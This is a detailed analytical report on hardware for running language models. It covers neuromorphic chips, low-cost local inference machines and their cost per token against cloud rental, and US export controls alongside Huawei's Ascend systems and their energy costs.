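The number of cards needed rises quickly with model size. An 8-billion-parameter model takes 84 cards and generates about 10,000 tokens a second for 28 users, a third of the smaller model's output on five times as many cards. Part of the difference arises because the larger model uses 8-bit numbers for its intermediate results, while the smaller one uses 4-bit. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b would need 440 cards in two racks, although its weights take up about 60 GB at 4 bits and fit on one H100.

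### How many chips a trillion parameters would need

A Loihi 2 chip has up to 120 million synapses. With one synapse per parameter, a trillion-parameter model would fill about 8,300 chips. Intel's largest system, Hala Point, has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses across 1,152 Loihi 2 chips, so the model would need about eight such systems.

Real models take up much more room. Abreu and colleagues' model has 370 million parameters and needs 31 chips, including seven for its last layer, which works out to about 12 million parameters per chip. At that density, a trillion parameters would take about 84,000 chips, or 73 Hala Points, and one Hala Point would hold a model of about 14 billion parameters. This is probably partly because Loihi 2 is not designed to pack weights of −1, 0 and +1 into two bits. The same memory also has to hold the neurons' states.

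Abreu and colleagues' system drew about 0.7 watts per chip, so 84,000 chips would draw 59 kilowatts, or about 15 kilowatts using the lower single-chip estimate. Two GPUs from Nvidia's GB300 cabinet can hold a trillion parameters at 4 bits and are rated at 2.8 kilowatts together. The Loihi 2 chips would use most of their energy while waiting, and most of the hardware would be idle for any one user.

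China's Darwin Monkey, a rack of 960 neuromorphic chips, has over two billion neurons and 100 billion synapses and draws about 2,000 watts, according to Patel and Singh. Going by synapse count alone, ten of these racks would be enough for the model and would draw 20 kilowatts. But they give no results for language models on this machine, so it is unknown how many synapses a real model would need there.

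### Sensors, robots and always-on devices

Event-driven chips are a poor match for text, because every new token passes through the whole model and the input has no idle periods. They are better suited to sensors. A microphone in a silent room or a camera facing an empty corridor produces the same signal for hours, so the chip does almost no work until something changes.

Intel says the first-generation Loihi has controlled a robot arm, steered a drone from camera images, and learned to recognise new smells in demonstrations. The chip used far less than one watt in most of them, compared with tens to hundreds of watts for ordinary processors. Xu and colleagues describe Speck, a chip that combines a camera sensor with spiking circuits and draws 0.7 to 15 milliwatts on typical vision tasks.

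*Accelerating Linear Recurrent Neural Networks for the Edge with Unstructured Sparsity* (2025) gives a more careful comparison, using a small network that removes noise from speech. Loihi 2 used 1.1 millijoules per time step and a Jetson Orin Nano used 36.5. At one step every 8 milliseconds, Loihi 2 would draw about 0.14 watts and the Jetson 4.6. A 15-watt-hour phone battery could power Loihi 2 for over four days or the Jetson for about three hours, if it powered nothing else in the device.

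The Jetson uses much less energy per step when it processes ten steps at once. It then needs 3.7 millijoules per step, about three times as much as Loihi 2, but the listener has to wait for ten steps of sound to arrive. The Jetson version also used 32-bit numbers, while the Loihi 2 version used 8-bit weights and 16-bit signals. The paper's attempt at an integer version for the Jetson brought no improvement, but according to the paper, a better one could reduce the gap.

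Small models are enough for these jobs, and saving even a few milliwatts helps a device that listens all day. The chip also serves only one user, so a GPU in its place could not batch requests from several users.

### Software or memory

Patel and Singh think progress depends mainly on better ways to train large spiking models and on more mature software. Richter and colleagues' results support this, since further training alone cut the model's arithmetic by more than three quarters. Only members of Intel's research community can get Loihi 2's software, whereas GPU programmers can choose from many free tools. Better software might also fit more weights on each chip, and using all the advertised synapses would cut the hardware for a trillion-parameter model by a factor of ten.

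That would still leave about 8,300 chips. A silent neuron saves energy, but its weights still take up memory, as do those of the unused experts in a mixture-of-experts model. On an event-driven chip those experts would receive no messages, but the chips that hold them would still draw idle power and cost money. DeBole and colleagues also found that the number of users NorthPole can serve is limited by how many KV caches fit in its memory, since its cores are fast enough for more.

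Each explanation is right for a different size of model. Below about a billion parameters, the weights fit on a few dozen chips, and the main problems are model quality and the state of the software. For the large models that people use for coding and research, the current chips have too little memory, even if the software improves. Designers could add external memory, as Groq and Cerebras did, but reading weights from it would use some of the energy that the design is meant to save.

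### What customers can buy

Loihi 2 was still a research platform in 2026. Intel deployed Hala Point at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, in 2024. According to Patel and Singh, IBM was moving NorthPole towards production, though DeBole and colleagues still called their system a research prototype in November 2025.

The Australian company BrainChip has gone further commercially with Akida, a spiking design for small devices that runs on milliwatts of power. It licenses the design to other chipmakers, including Frontgrade Gaisler, which makes chips for spacecraft. NASA has evaluated Akida for use in space.

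BrainChip has also raised money for a version that would run language models with about 1.2 billion parameters entirely on the device. At 4 bits per parameter, such a model needs 600 MB, nearly three times the memory on IBM's 800-square-millimetre NorthPole chip. A cheap chip for small devices would almost certainly have to keep the weights in separate memory and fetch them for each token.

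## Running a large model in a small office or at home

BrainChip is aiming at models of about a billion parameters for small devices. Some companies and hobbyists want to run models hundreds of times larger on their own premises, and the main obstacle is again memory. DeepSeek-R1 takes up about 400 GB with 4-bit weights. A machine that can hold the model needs little else to serve one user. To generate 20 tokens a second, it has to read about 370 GB a second from memory, a ninth of what an H100 can read, and almost any recent graphics card can do the arithmetic.

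### Skymizer's HTX-301

Yuan and Long argue for a chip with fewer arithmetic units, so that an older and cheaper factory can make it, and for spending the money saved on large amounts of ordinary memory. They would accept less bandwidth than HBM gives, as long as the text still appears at reading speed. On a chip with a ridge point below 64, 16 users of a dense 4-bit model, about as many as a small site has, would keep all the arithmetic units busy.

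Yuan and Long's example is Skymizer's HTX-301, which uses DDR5 memory and a 28-nanometre process, whose wafers cost about a sixth as much as leading-edge ones. Each chip does 3.68 TFLOPS and reads 102 GB a second, so its ridge point is 36 FLOPs per byte. They price the chips at about $1,000 each and the memory at $20 per GB, so a card with eight chips and 512 GB costs about $18,000 in parts and $19,000 assembled. A smaller card with four chips and 128 GB costs about $7,000, and four of those in one server can also hold R1.

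| Set-up for DeepSeek-R1 at 4 bits | Users | Tokens/s per user | Purchase price | Cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One eight-chip card | 1 | 16 | $19,000 | $20 |
| Server with four four-chip cards | 2 | 20.3 | $28,000 | $12 |
| Eight such servers | 16 | 20.3 | $224,000 | $12 |

The $12 per million tokens is about 46 times the $0.26 that Yuan and Long calculate for a large GPU cluster. Electricity alone costs about $0.90 per million tokens, more than three times the cluster's total cost. Buying more servers does not lower the cost per token, because each one still serves only two users.

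The two-user capacity is also limiting because R1 reasons at length before it answers. If a typical response takes 3,000 tokens, the $28,000 server can finish about 49 an hour, or two or three per person in an office of 20.

The cards' low arithmetic throughput slows down prefill. Processing an 8,000-token prompt takes the server at least 10 seconds at its peak rate, and a 100,000-token prompt, which is common for coding agents, takes over two minutes. Skymizer (2026) intends customers to run prefill on GPUs they already own. The $28,000 price doesn't include a GPU, and it doesn't seem to include a server either, since four cards at $7,000 each already come to that amount.

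### Rated speeds, and production in 2027

Nobody has published a measurement of R1 on the HTX-301. The 20.3 tokens a second is a rating, and Yuan and Long calculated the 16 tokens a second from it by allowing for the extra data that a lone user's tokens need. The rating is at least physically plausible, because producing 40.6 tokens a second in total requires reading about 590 GB a second, 36% of what the server's 16 chips can read. Yuan and Long's prices and specifications for the card come from Skymizer itself.

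The card isn't on sale. Skymizer and MiTAC (2026) expect chip production to begin in the first quarter of 2027. The largest model they report Skymizer demonstrating has 30 billion parameters and ran on evaluation hardware in June 2026. At the SC26 supercomputing conference in November, they showed a server with eight cards and 2 TB of memory for Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up 1.56 TB, but they were still validating the server. In May, the Institute for Information Industry (2026), a Taiwanese think tank, announced a first deployment for the New Taipei Metro. Because production hasn't started, that project can only involve early chips.

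The card's specifications have also varied. In April it had six chips and 384 GB of memory, too little for R1 at the 400 GB that Yuan and Long give. The July paper describes four-chip and eight-chip versions, and the SC26 server works out at 256 GB per card. TechRadar's *Tiny company steals AMD's thunder and challenges Nvidia* even lists the memory as DDR4.

### Cheap capacity, ordinary bandwidth

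By Yuan and Long's formula, the HTX-301 server uses only about 5% of its peak arithmetic capacity when running R1. They criticise GPUs for the same "single-digit" utilisation, but the HTX-301's idle units cost much less.

The HTX-301 server costs $55 per GB of memory, against $547 for the $350,000 H100 server. Its memory bandwidth is more expensive, at about $17 per GB/s against about $13. It therefore makes sense for a buyer who has to hold a big model but serves very few people.

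The H100 server's $21 per million tokens, compared with $12 for the HTX-301, comes from a weak benchmark in which the server reached 8% of the speed its memory allows. If it reached 36%, as the HTX-301's rating assumes for its own memory, it would generate about 1,150 tokens a second for the same 16 users, at $5 per million. The HTX-301 still has a far lower entry price, but it probably costs more per token.

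Yuan and Long's other main claim, that the card needs nothing the AI boom has made scarce, is true of HBM and leading-edge factories but not of ordinary memory. The price of ordinary memory also rose in 2026, and their paper reports that Apple withdrew its larger memory options because of the shortage.

### Mac Studio, DGX Spark and RTX Spark

Apple's Mac Studio is a desktop computer whose processor and graphics cores share one pool of memory, so a model can use most of it. The version with the M3 Ultra chip reads memory at 819 GB a second. In March 2025 Apple sold it with 512 GB of memory for $9,499, according to TechRadar's *Apple will now sell you a Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM* (2026). This complete computer costs half as much as the eight-chip HTX-301 card, which has the same memory capacity and bandwidth.

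Apple withdrew the 512 GB Mac Studio in March 2026 and the 256 GB version by May, when MacRumors' *Apple Cuts More Mac Studio and Mac Mini RAM Options* (2026) reported waits of 9 to 10 weeks for the remaining models. Yuan and Long dismissed the Mac Studio in July because it was then limited to 96 GB. Apple has since released an M5 Ultra version, which starts at $22,299 with 512 GB. Upgrading from 96 to 512 GB now costs $15,500, up from $4,000 in 2025.

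Nvidia's RTX Spark, announced in June 2026, puts a chip similar to the DGX Spark's into laptops and compact desktops. Both offer 128 GB of memory. According to press reports, the RTX Spark reads about 300 GB a second from memory. Yuan and Long's ratios imply about 273 GB a second for the DGX Spark.

Capacity and bandwidth are enough to estimate what each machine can do. In the table below, 4-bit weights take up three quarters of the memory, which leaves the rest for caches and the operating system. The mixture-of-experts column assumes that each token uses one eighteenth of the weights, as in R1.

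| Machine | Memory | Largest model | Tokens/s, dense | Tokens/s, mixture of experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGX Spark | 128 GB | 192 billion | 2.8 | 52 |
| RTX Spark | 128 GB | 192 billion | 3.1 | 57 |
| Mac Studio, M3 Ultra | 96 GB | 144 billion | 11 | 206 |
| Mac Studio, M5 Ultra | 512 GB | 768 billion | 2.1 | 39 |
| HTX-301, eight-chip card | 512 GB | 768 billion | 2.1 | 39 |

These speeds are upper limits for one user and a model that fills the machine. Real speeds may be a third to a half as high. The M5 Ultra row is a little low because it uses the M3 Ultra's bandwidth, and Stout reports in *Mac Studio M5 Max, M5 Ultra* that the new chips read memory faster.

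The dense column shows why local users prefer mixture-of-experts models. A dense model big enough to fill a Spark would generate about three tokens a second, slower than most people read. R1 fits only on the two 512 GB machines, where it can generate at most about 44 tokens a second. The Mac should also process prompts much faster than the HTX-301 card. The M3 Ultra has twice the card's arithmetic speed, and Evans (2026), in *Apple introduces new Mac Studio with M5 Max and M5 Ultra*, reports Apple's claim that the M5 Ultra has up to 4.3 times the arithmetic speed of the M3 Ultra.

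Evans also reports that owners can link several Mac Studios for inference, although Yuan and Long write that the machines cannot pool their memory. The link need not be fast for one user, because if each of two machines holds half of R1's layers, only about 14 kB per token has to cross between them. The machines take turns, so the pair can hold a larger model than one machine could but doesn't generate text any faster. A 256 GB Mac Studio cost $11,299 in the configuration that Engadget's *Apple Mac Studio (M5 Ultra) review* tested, so two cost about as much as one with 512 GB.

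HP and others now build desk-side machines that can run R1 on a single GB300 GPU, with 748 GB of memory in total. Yuan and Long's claim that an eight-GPU server is the smallest GPU system that can run R1 is therefore out of date. The reseller pi3g's *Nvidia GB300 Specs* lists about 35 tokens a second for one request to a 550-billion-parameter model. Nobody independent has confirmed that figure, but it is in line with the machine's bandwidth. The machine's slower memory reads 900 GB a second, enough for up to 49 tokens a second on R1 even if the GPU's own HBM held none of the weights.

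### Phones and laptops

Phones and many laptops have a neural processing unit (NPU), a small accelerator designed to use little power. It shares the device's memory with other running programs, which usually limits it to models of a few billion parameters. A 7-billion-parameter model stored at 4 bits per parameter takes up 3.5 GB.

Add-on modules for small computers are in the same range. *Geniatech Enables Local LLM Inference with RK1828 and Hailo-10 M.2 AI Accelerators* (Mendoza, October 2026) describes a 20-watt card with 5 GB of memory for models of 3 to 7 billion parameters. Geniatech claims over 100 tokens a second but doesn't name the model. At 4 bits per parameter, that speed would require reading 150 GB a second from memory for the smallest of these models and 350 GB for the largest. The larger figure is more than a DGX Spark can read, so the claim probably refers to the smaller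 models.

According to *Deep X XM2 NPU*, the Korean company DeepX is planning a 5-watt processor with up to 64 GB of memory. It is meant to run mixture-of-experts models of 20 to 100 billion parameters at 20 to 30 tokens a second. A 100-billion-parameter model would fit, and if it used the same share of its parameters for each token as R1, it would need only about 70 GB a second of memory bandwidth. But the design doesn't go to the factory until about March 2027, and 64 GB is several times the memory of a typical phone.

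### Air-cooled servers at SC26

Several vendors at SC26 were selling to companies with an ordinary server room and no liquid cooling. The Dutch company Axelera has been shipping its Europa chip since September 2026, and its next design, Titania, draws up to 400 watts per chip. Stevens (2026), in *Power-efficient inference chips let enterprises own AI hardware*, reports Axelera's claim that a 6-kilowatt Titania server can perform like a data-centre GPU and fit into existing racks of 20 to 30 kilowatts. Axelera's head of product put the price of a GPU rack at $1 million or more.

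Performance per watt is a poor guide to whether these chips can run a large language model. Europa does 629 trillion 8-bit operations a second and reads 200 GB a second from memory, according to All About Circuits. Its ridge point, the number of operations it must do per byte read to run at full speed, is therefore about 3,100, five times the H100's. That suits tasks such as processing camera images, which do many operations on little data. But a dense 70-billion-parameter model at 4 bits could write at most six tokens a second, because the chip must read all 35 GB of weights for each one. Whether Titania does better depends mostly on its memory.

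The American company Positron, like Skymizer, uses commodity memory instead of HBM. Knight (2026), in *Inference drives two-thirds of AI workloads, changing chip deployment*, reports that Oracle is deploying about 340 of Positron's Atlas servers in its cloud. Atlas runs on a programmable chip, and Positron plans to finish designing its own chip early in 2027. Its biggest named customer is a cloud company, so a small office would be more likely to rent a Positron server than to own one. Both reports are interviews with the vendors' own staff.

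### Owning against renting

The cloud provider Hyperstack advertised Nvidia's B300 GPU from $3.50 an hour in May 2026. Each has 288 GB of memory, so two of them hold R1 at 4 bits for $7 an hour. Owning a machine becomes cheaper than renting the pair after

hours = purchase price ÷ (rent per hour − electricity per hour)

The table uses Yuan and Long's electricity price and assumes that the Mac draws 300 watts. A working year is 2,000 hours.

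| Machine | Price | Break-even | In working hours only | Running day and night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTX-301, one eight-chip card | $19,000 | 2,740 hours | 1.4 years | 114 days |
| Mac Studio, 512 GB | $22,299 | 3,210 hours | 1.6 years | 134 days |
| HTX-301 server | $28,000 | 4,080 hours | 2 years | 170 days |

If the provider rents only whole eight-GPU servers, the rent is $28 an hour and the HTX-301 server breaks even after about 1,000 hours.

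This calculation favours ownership because it doesn't account for speed. The rented pair reads memory about ten times as fast as the HTX-301 server, so a customer with a queue of overnight jobs could rent it for six minutes, at $0.70, to do what the owned server does in an hour for $1.73. The break-even times in the table apply to someone who needs one or two answers at a time throughout the day and would leave rented GPUs mostly idle.

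Such a customer would normally pay by the token instead. In February 2026 the cloud company Crusoe charged $5.40 per million output tokens for R1. At that price, the HTX-301 server saves about $4.50 per million after electricity. It has to generate 6.2 billion tokens to recover its purchase price, which takes almost five years of continuous use at 3.5 million a day. Cloud customers also pay for their prompts. If those charges doubled the bill, the server would recover its price in a little over two years, but the owner would also need a GPU to process the prompts.

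Kasm Technologies, which sells software for private AI workspaces, claims its system costs the same as per-seat subscriptions at about 40 users per server. If a subscription costs $25 a month, 40 subscriptions cost $24,000 over two years, which is a believable price for a server. But Kasm's example is a 30-billion-parameter model running on Intel processors without a GPU, and 40 subscribers to a commercial service would get a far larger model.

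### Reasons to pay more per token

Running a model of R1's size locally therefore rarely saves money, and the case for it depends mostly on other benefits, most often confidentiality. Skymizer gives the example of chip-design companies that cannot risk sending unreleased designs to an outside coding assistant. A field technology officer at the IT company Insight told IT Brew's *The case for bringing AI compute in-house (and on a road trip)* that a bank could process a loan application on its own machine and delete the files immediately, without wondering who had configured the cloud service. The bank would still have to secure that machine, and a carelessly run office server could be easier to break into than a large provider's.

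Owners also gain some independence from cloud companies, which can raise their prices or retire a model that a customer's software relies on. A downloaded open-weight model stays the same until its owner replaces it. Buyers still depend on the hardware maker for the initial purchase, though. They could not order a 512 GB Mac Studio from Apple in the summer of 2026, and the same upgrade now costs almost four times as much as in 2025.

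The cost per token depends most on how steadily the machine is used. If the HTX-301 server runs only in office hours, its cost per million tokens rises from $12 to about $49, even with both users always busy. Running agents overnight spreads the purchase price over more tokens, and the Insight officer runs his agents from six in the evening to six in the morning. He used 11 million tokens in 90 minutes on one of the GB300 desk-side machines. Most of those were probably prompt tokens, but even if the agents wrote only a tenth of them, a single HTX-301 card would need 19 hours to write that tenth.

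A fixed cost can also make people willing to try things they would avoid if they paid for each use. Alex Lisle, chief technology officer of the cybersecurity company Reality Defender, has four DGX Sparks running different open models, some writing code and others looking for faults in it. The same loop on cloud models took eight or nine rounds per task and used millions of tokens. He told IT Brew that the loop is worth running only because he doesn't pay for the tokens. His models are much smaller than R1, and he uses them for routine jobs such as fixing workflows and reports.

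## Huawei's Ascend systems under export controls

The United States has restricted exports of the best accelerators to China since October 2022, and the Chinese government now limits imports of some chips that the United States allows. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and electronics company, fills part of the gap with its Ascend accelerators. Chinese companies can run the largest open-weight models on them, but Ascend chips use more electricity per token, and Huawei cannot make enough to meet demand.

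### What the US rules measure

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses exports, issued the first controls on AI chips in October 2022. The controls applied to chips that exceeded both a limit on computing speed and a limit of 600 GB a second on links to other chips. Nvidia gave the H800, the GPU that ran DeepSeek's service in early 2025, slower links to keep it under the second limit.

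A year later the bureau dropped link speed as a criterion. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defines a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

The H200 does 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of 15,832, according to Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs a licence, which the bureau normally refuses for China.

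A limit on TPP alone would let a manufacturer sell several small chips in place of one big one. The rule therefore adds performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) describes density as the replacement for link speed. Chips need a licence or prior notice if they have a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

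Nvidia designed the H20 to fit just under these limits, with a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9. Neither measure includes memory.

### Why the H20 was good at inference

The H20 does 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, about 15% of the H100's rate. But it has more HBM than the H100 (96 GB versus 80 GB) and reads it faster (4 TB a second versus 3.35). Its ridge point is therefore 74 operations per byte, compared with 591 for the H100.

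With the 70-billion-parameter model from the first section stored at 8 bits, the H20 has memory for 19 conversations of 8,000 tokens, and the H100 has memory for seven. Each step on the H20 reads about 95 GB in 24 milliseconds, so it can generate about 800 tokens a second, compared with 296 on the H100. This example favours the H20 because the model nearly fills the H100's memory. With 4-bit weights, the gap is proportionally smaller, with the H20 generating about 1,930 tokens a second and the H100 about 1,430.

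The H20 is much worse at tasks limited by arithmetic speed. At its peak rate, it takes 3.8 seconds to process an 8,000-token prompt, compared with 0.57 seconds for the H100. Training also processes many tokens at once, so the H20 is poorly suited to it. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips to China* calls the H200 six times more powerful than the H20. That is about right for arithmetic speed, but the H200 has only 1.2 times the H20's memory bandwidth.

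In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence for the H20 and for other chips with similar memory or link bandwidth. It cleared the H20 for sale again that summer.

### The rules of 2025 and 2026

Two rules from January 2025 dealt with other ways around the controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) required chip factories and packaging companies to carry out additional checks on their customers. The AI Diffusion Rule would have set up licensing for most of the world, but the government never enforced it and formally withdrew it in November 2026.

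In January 2026 the bureau loosened its controls. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case approval of sales to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB a second. The H200 meets both conditions easily. AMD's MI325X narrowly meets them, with a TPP of 20,800 and 6,000 GB a second.

The exporter may ship to China at most half as many units of a product as it ships to American customers. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. posts official H200 and MI325X AI GPU export rules to China* points out that this effectively rules out chips made only for China. A new H20 with no American buyers would have a quota of zero.

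Chinese companies had also been renting restricted chips in other countries. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, recorded in January 2025, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis named TikTok's owner, ByteDance, as a top customer of Oracle's and Google's clouds. A rule the bureau issued in November 2026 requires a licence when a data centre anywhere gives Chinese-owned companies access to more than 12 million TPP, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). That equals about 750 H200s, or two-fifths as many GPUs as the 1,800 or so that ran DeepSeek's whole service in early 2025. Operators already over the limit have 90 days to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

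### CloudMatrix384

Huawei compensates for weaker chips by connecting more of them. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of 384 Ascend 910 chips in 16 racks, four of which hold only network switches. The chips exchange data almost as fast between servers as within one, with bandwidth less than 3% lower and less than a microsecond of added delay.

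SemiAnalysis compared the system with Nvidia's 72-GPU GB200 cabinet in April 2025. The power figures are its estimates.

| | CloudMatrix384 | GB200 NVL72 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| 16-bit compute | 300,000 TFLOPS | 180,000 TFLOPS | 1.7 |
| Memory | 49 TB | 14 TB | 3.6 |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,229 TB/s | 576 TB/s | 2.1 |
| Power | 559 kW | 145 kW | 3.9 |

A trillion-parameter model at 8 bits would take up 2% of CloudMatrix's memory, so the export controls do not stop Chinese companies from running models of any current size. But the system uses about 2.3 times as much power per unit of arithmetic as the Nvidia cabinet, and 1.8 times as much per unit of memory bandwidth.

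Zuo and colleagues tested it with DeepSeek-R1, placing one expert on each of 320 dies (each chip has two). Each chip generated 1,943 tokens a second when each user received at least 20 tokens a second, and 538 when each user received at least 67. DeepSeek's own H800s averaged 1,850 each.

The two numbers are less comparable than they look, because DeepSeek's is an average over real traffic and Huawei's comes from a controlled test. The paper also claims better efficiency than published H100 results, measured in tokens per unit of peak arithmetic, but that depends on which result is used. LMSYS's best result, about 2,800 tokens a second per H100 with shorter prompts, is more efficient than Huawei's by that measure. Employees of Huawei and SiliconFlow, its Chinese partner in the work, wrote the paper.

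### The extra electricity

CloudMatrix draws about 1.46 kilowatts per chip. At the measured speeds, it uses 0.75 joules to write a token and 0.22 to read a prompt token, or 0.97 joules for one of each. SemiAnalysis's May 2026 results for the GB200 cabinet imply that each GPU writes about 7,000 tokens a second, and reads as many prompt tokens, when each user receives 25 tokens a second. At 2 kilowatts per GPU, that is 0.29 joules for one of each.

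CloudMatrix therefore used about three times as much energy for the same work. Part of the gap comes from the Nvidia system's 4-bit weights and from an extra year of software improvements. The hardware alone would account for a factor of about two.

The extra 0.68 joules per token is 0.19 kilowatt-hours per million output tokens. At Yuan and Long's price of $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, that electricity costs about four cents, which is significant compared with the GB200's total cost of about nine cents at that speed. At $0.05 per kilowatt-hour, it costs one cent. An Ascend operator has the same power bill per token as a competitor with Nvidia hardware if its electricity price is a third of the competitor's.

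The extra power demand for the 168 billion tokens a day that DeepSeek generated in early 2025 would average about 1.3 megawatts, which is easy to supply. A service a hundred times larger would need an extra 130 megawatts. That is manageable in a region with spare generating capacity, but much less so where data centres are already waiting for grid connections.

### The Ascend 950

Huawei split its 2026 generation into two chips, the 950PR, mainly for prefill, and the 950DT, for decode and training. *Следующее поколение DeepSeek будут обучать на китайских ускорителях Huawei Ascend* (2026) gives most of their specifications, and Megaobzor's *У Huawei заказали 160 тысяч ускорителей Ascend 950DT* gives the 950DT's approximate compute. The 950PR's 8-bit rate in the table is half its stated 4-bit rate.

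| Chip | 8-bit TFLOPS | TPP | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Ridge point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 96 GB | 4 TB/s | 74 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 412 |
| Ascend 910 in CloudMatrix | 1,500 | 12,000 | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | 470 |
| Ascend 950PR | 890 | 7,100 | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s | 560 |
| Ascend 950DT | 1,000 | 8,000 | 144 GB | 4 TB/s | 250 |

The 950DT is slower at 8-bit arithmetic than the older chip but reads memory faster, which suits decode. Its memory bandwidth is about half that of Nvidia's B200.

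The systems are also growing. Huawei has announced one with 8,192 of its 950DT chips, and The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* reports that clusters may soon reach 100,000 Ascend chips. DeepSeek plans to run its models on at least 160,000 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, where coal and wind power are cheap. Those chips would have the memory bandwidth of about 133,000 H200s but the arithmetic throughput of only about 81,000. Gerke's *Huawei Ascend 950DT* describes the cluster as gigawatt-scale, but at CloudMatrix's power per chip it would draw about 230 megawatts, so the gigawatt figure is either imprecise or includes later expansion.

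### Running models on Ascend

Chinese companies now run large models on Ascend routinely. DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026 after working with Huawei's engineers, and Huawei's full range of Ascend systems supported it on the first day, according to *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). DeepSeek gave early access to Huawei, but not to Nvidia or AMD, so that Huawei could optimise its software. This may be one reason AMD's software ran V4 badly at first.

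On 1 December DeepSeek published DeepInfer, the code it uses in production to run V4.1 Flash on Ascend (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). DeepSeek said its own operations had validated Ascend for inference "at the highest standards", according to Chu's *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (2026) in the Global Times, a Chinese state-owned newspaper. The statement includes no speeds or costs, but owners of Ascend servers can now measure them with the published code.

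The hardware has influenced the models most clearly in their number formats. The Ascend 910 has no circuits for 8-bit floating-point numbers (FP8), the format in which DeepSeek published R1. Zuo and colleagues converted the model to 8-bit integers, which represent a mixture of very large and very small values less well because their steps are evenly spaced, and reported accuracy comparable to that of DeepSeek's official service on 16 benchmarks. In August 2025 DeepSeek said it had chosen the FP8 variant in its V3.1 model for the coming generation of Chinese chips, and Huawei's Ascend 950 series supports FP8.

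The mixture-of-experts design is weaker evidence, because reading few weights per token suits any accelerator short of memory bandwidth. Tom's Hardware suggests that V4 suits the 950PR because it uses only about 37 billion of up to a trillion parameters for each token. But R1 also uses about 37 billion, and DeepSeek trained it on Nvidia's H800s. Huawei's own Pangu Ultra MoE has almost the same shape, with 39 billion of its 718 billion parameters active.

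### Training on Ascend

Training on Ascend chips is much less well established. It requires more arithmetic than decode, and thousands of chips must work together for weeks, so one failure can interrupt the whole run. Huawei says it trained Pangu Ultra MoE on about 6,000 Ascend chips, but in September 2026 The Straits Times still described frontier Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek as largely reliant on Nvidia for training.

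DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950 in 2027 (Li, 2026, *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*). If that happens, V5 will be the first large DeepSeek model to go through its initial training on Ascend.

### How many chips Huawei can make

Huawei aimed to produce about 750,000 units of the 950PR in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, which expected demand to exceed that. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, makes them in a 7-nanometre-class process without the extreme-ultraviolet machines that its foreign competitors use. It gets substantially fewer working chips from each wafer than TSMC does. The 950PR is probably a large chip, which would reduce the number further because larger chips are more likely to contain a flaw.

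High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the other limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) extended the controls to HBM sold separately. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that Huawei had relied heavily on Samsung HBM bought earlier and on dies that TSMC had made for an intermediary. The 950 series uses HBM that Huawei designed itself, and the 160,000 chips for Inner Mongolia alone need 23 million GB of it.

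Prices reflect the shortage. The 950PR's price rose about 20% after V4 came out. Huawei later raised the 950DT's price by 60% and blamed a component shortage, according to Inc. Russia, a business news site. It did not say which components, though HBM is an obvious candidate.

### The H200s in Hong Kong

By May 2026 the US government had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200 chips each, but Nvidia had delivered none, according to Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026). Chinese buyers had pulled back after guidance from Beijing. In July a US official still described sales as minimal.

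Sales then rose for a few months. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products, the family that includes the H200, in the quarter to 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said without giving a reason that it was no longer shipping them, as Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* reports.

Most of the chips apparently never reached their buyers. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, while several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each. The stockpile estimate comes from two anonymous sources and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At an assumed $30,000 each, 600,000 chips would be worth $18 billion, over seven times the quarter's sales. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of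 them as sold, or the estimate is too high.

If it is right, the chips in Hong Kong have 2.4 times the combined memory bandwidth of all the 950PRs Huawei planned to make in 2026, and about 1.8 times the computing power. CNA also cites a July report by The Information that Beijing would allow companies fewer than 200,000 H200s, for training, and wanted them to favour Chinese processors for inference.

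### Do the controls hold China back?

Some evidence suggests that the controls limit how many people Chinese companies can serve. By late October an eight-GPU H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China, three times as much as a year earlier, according to CNA. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that Nvidia may legally export, worth over $35 billion at list price. Companies with enough good accelerators would have little reason to buy so many weaker cards.

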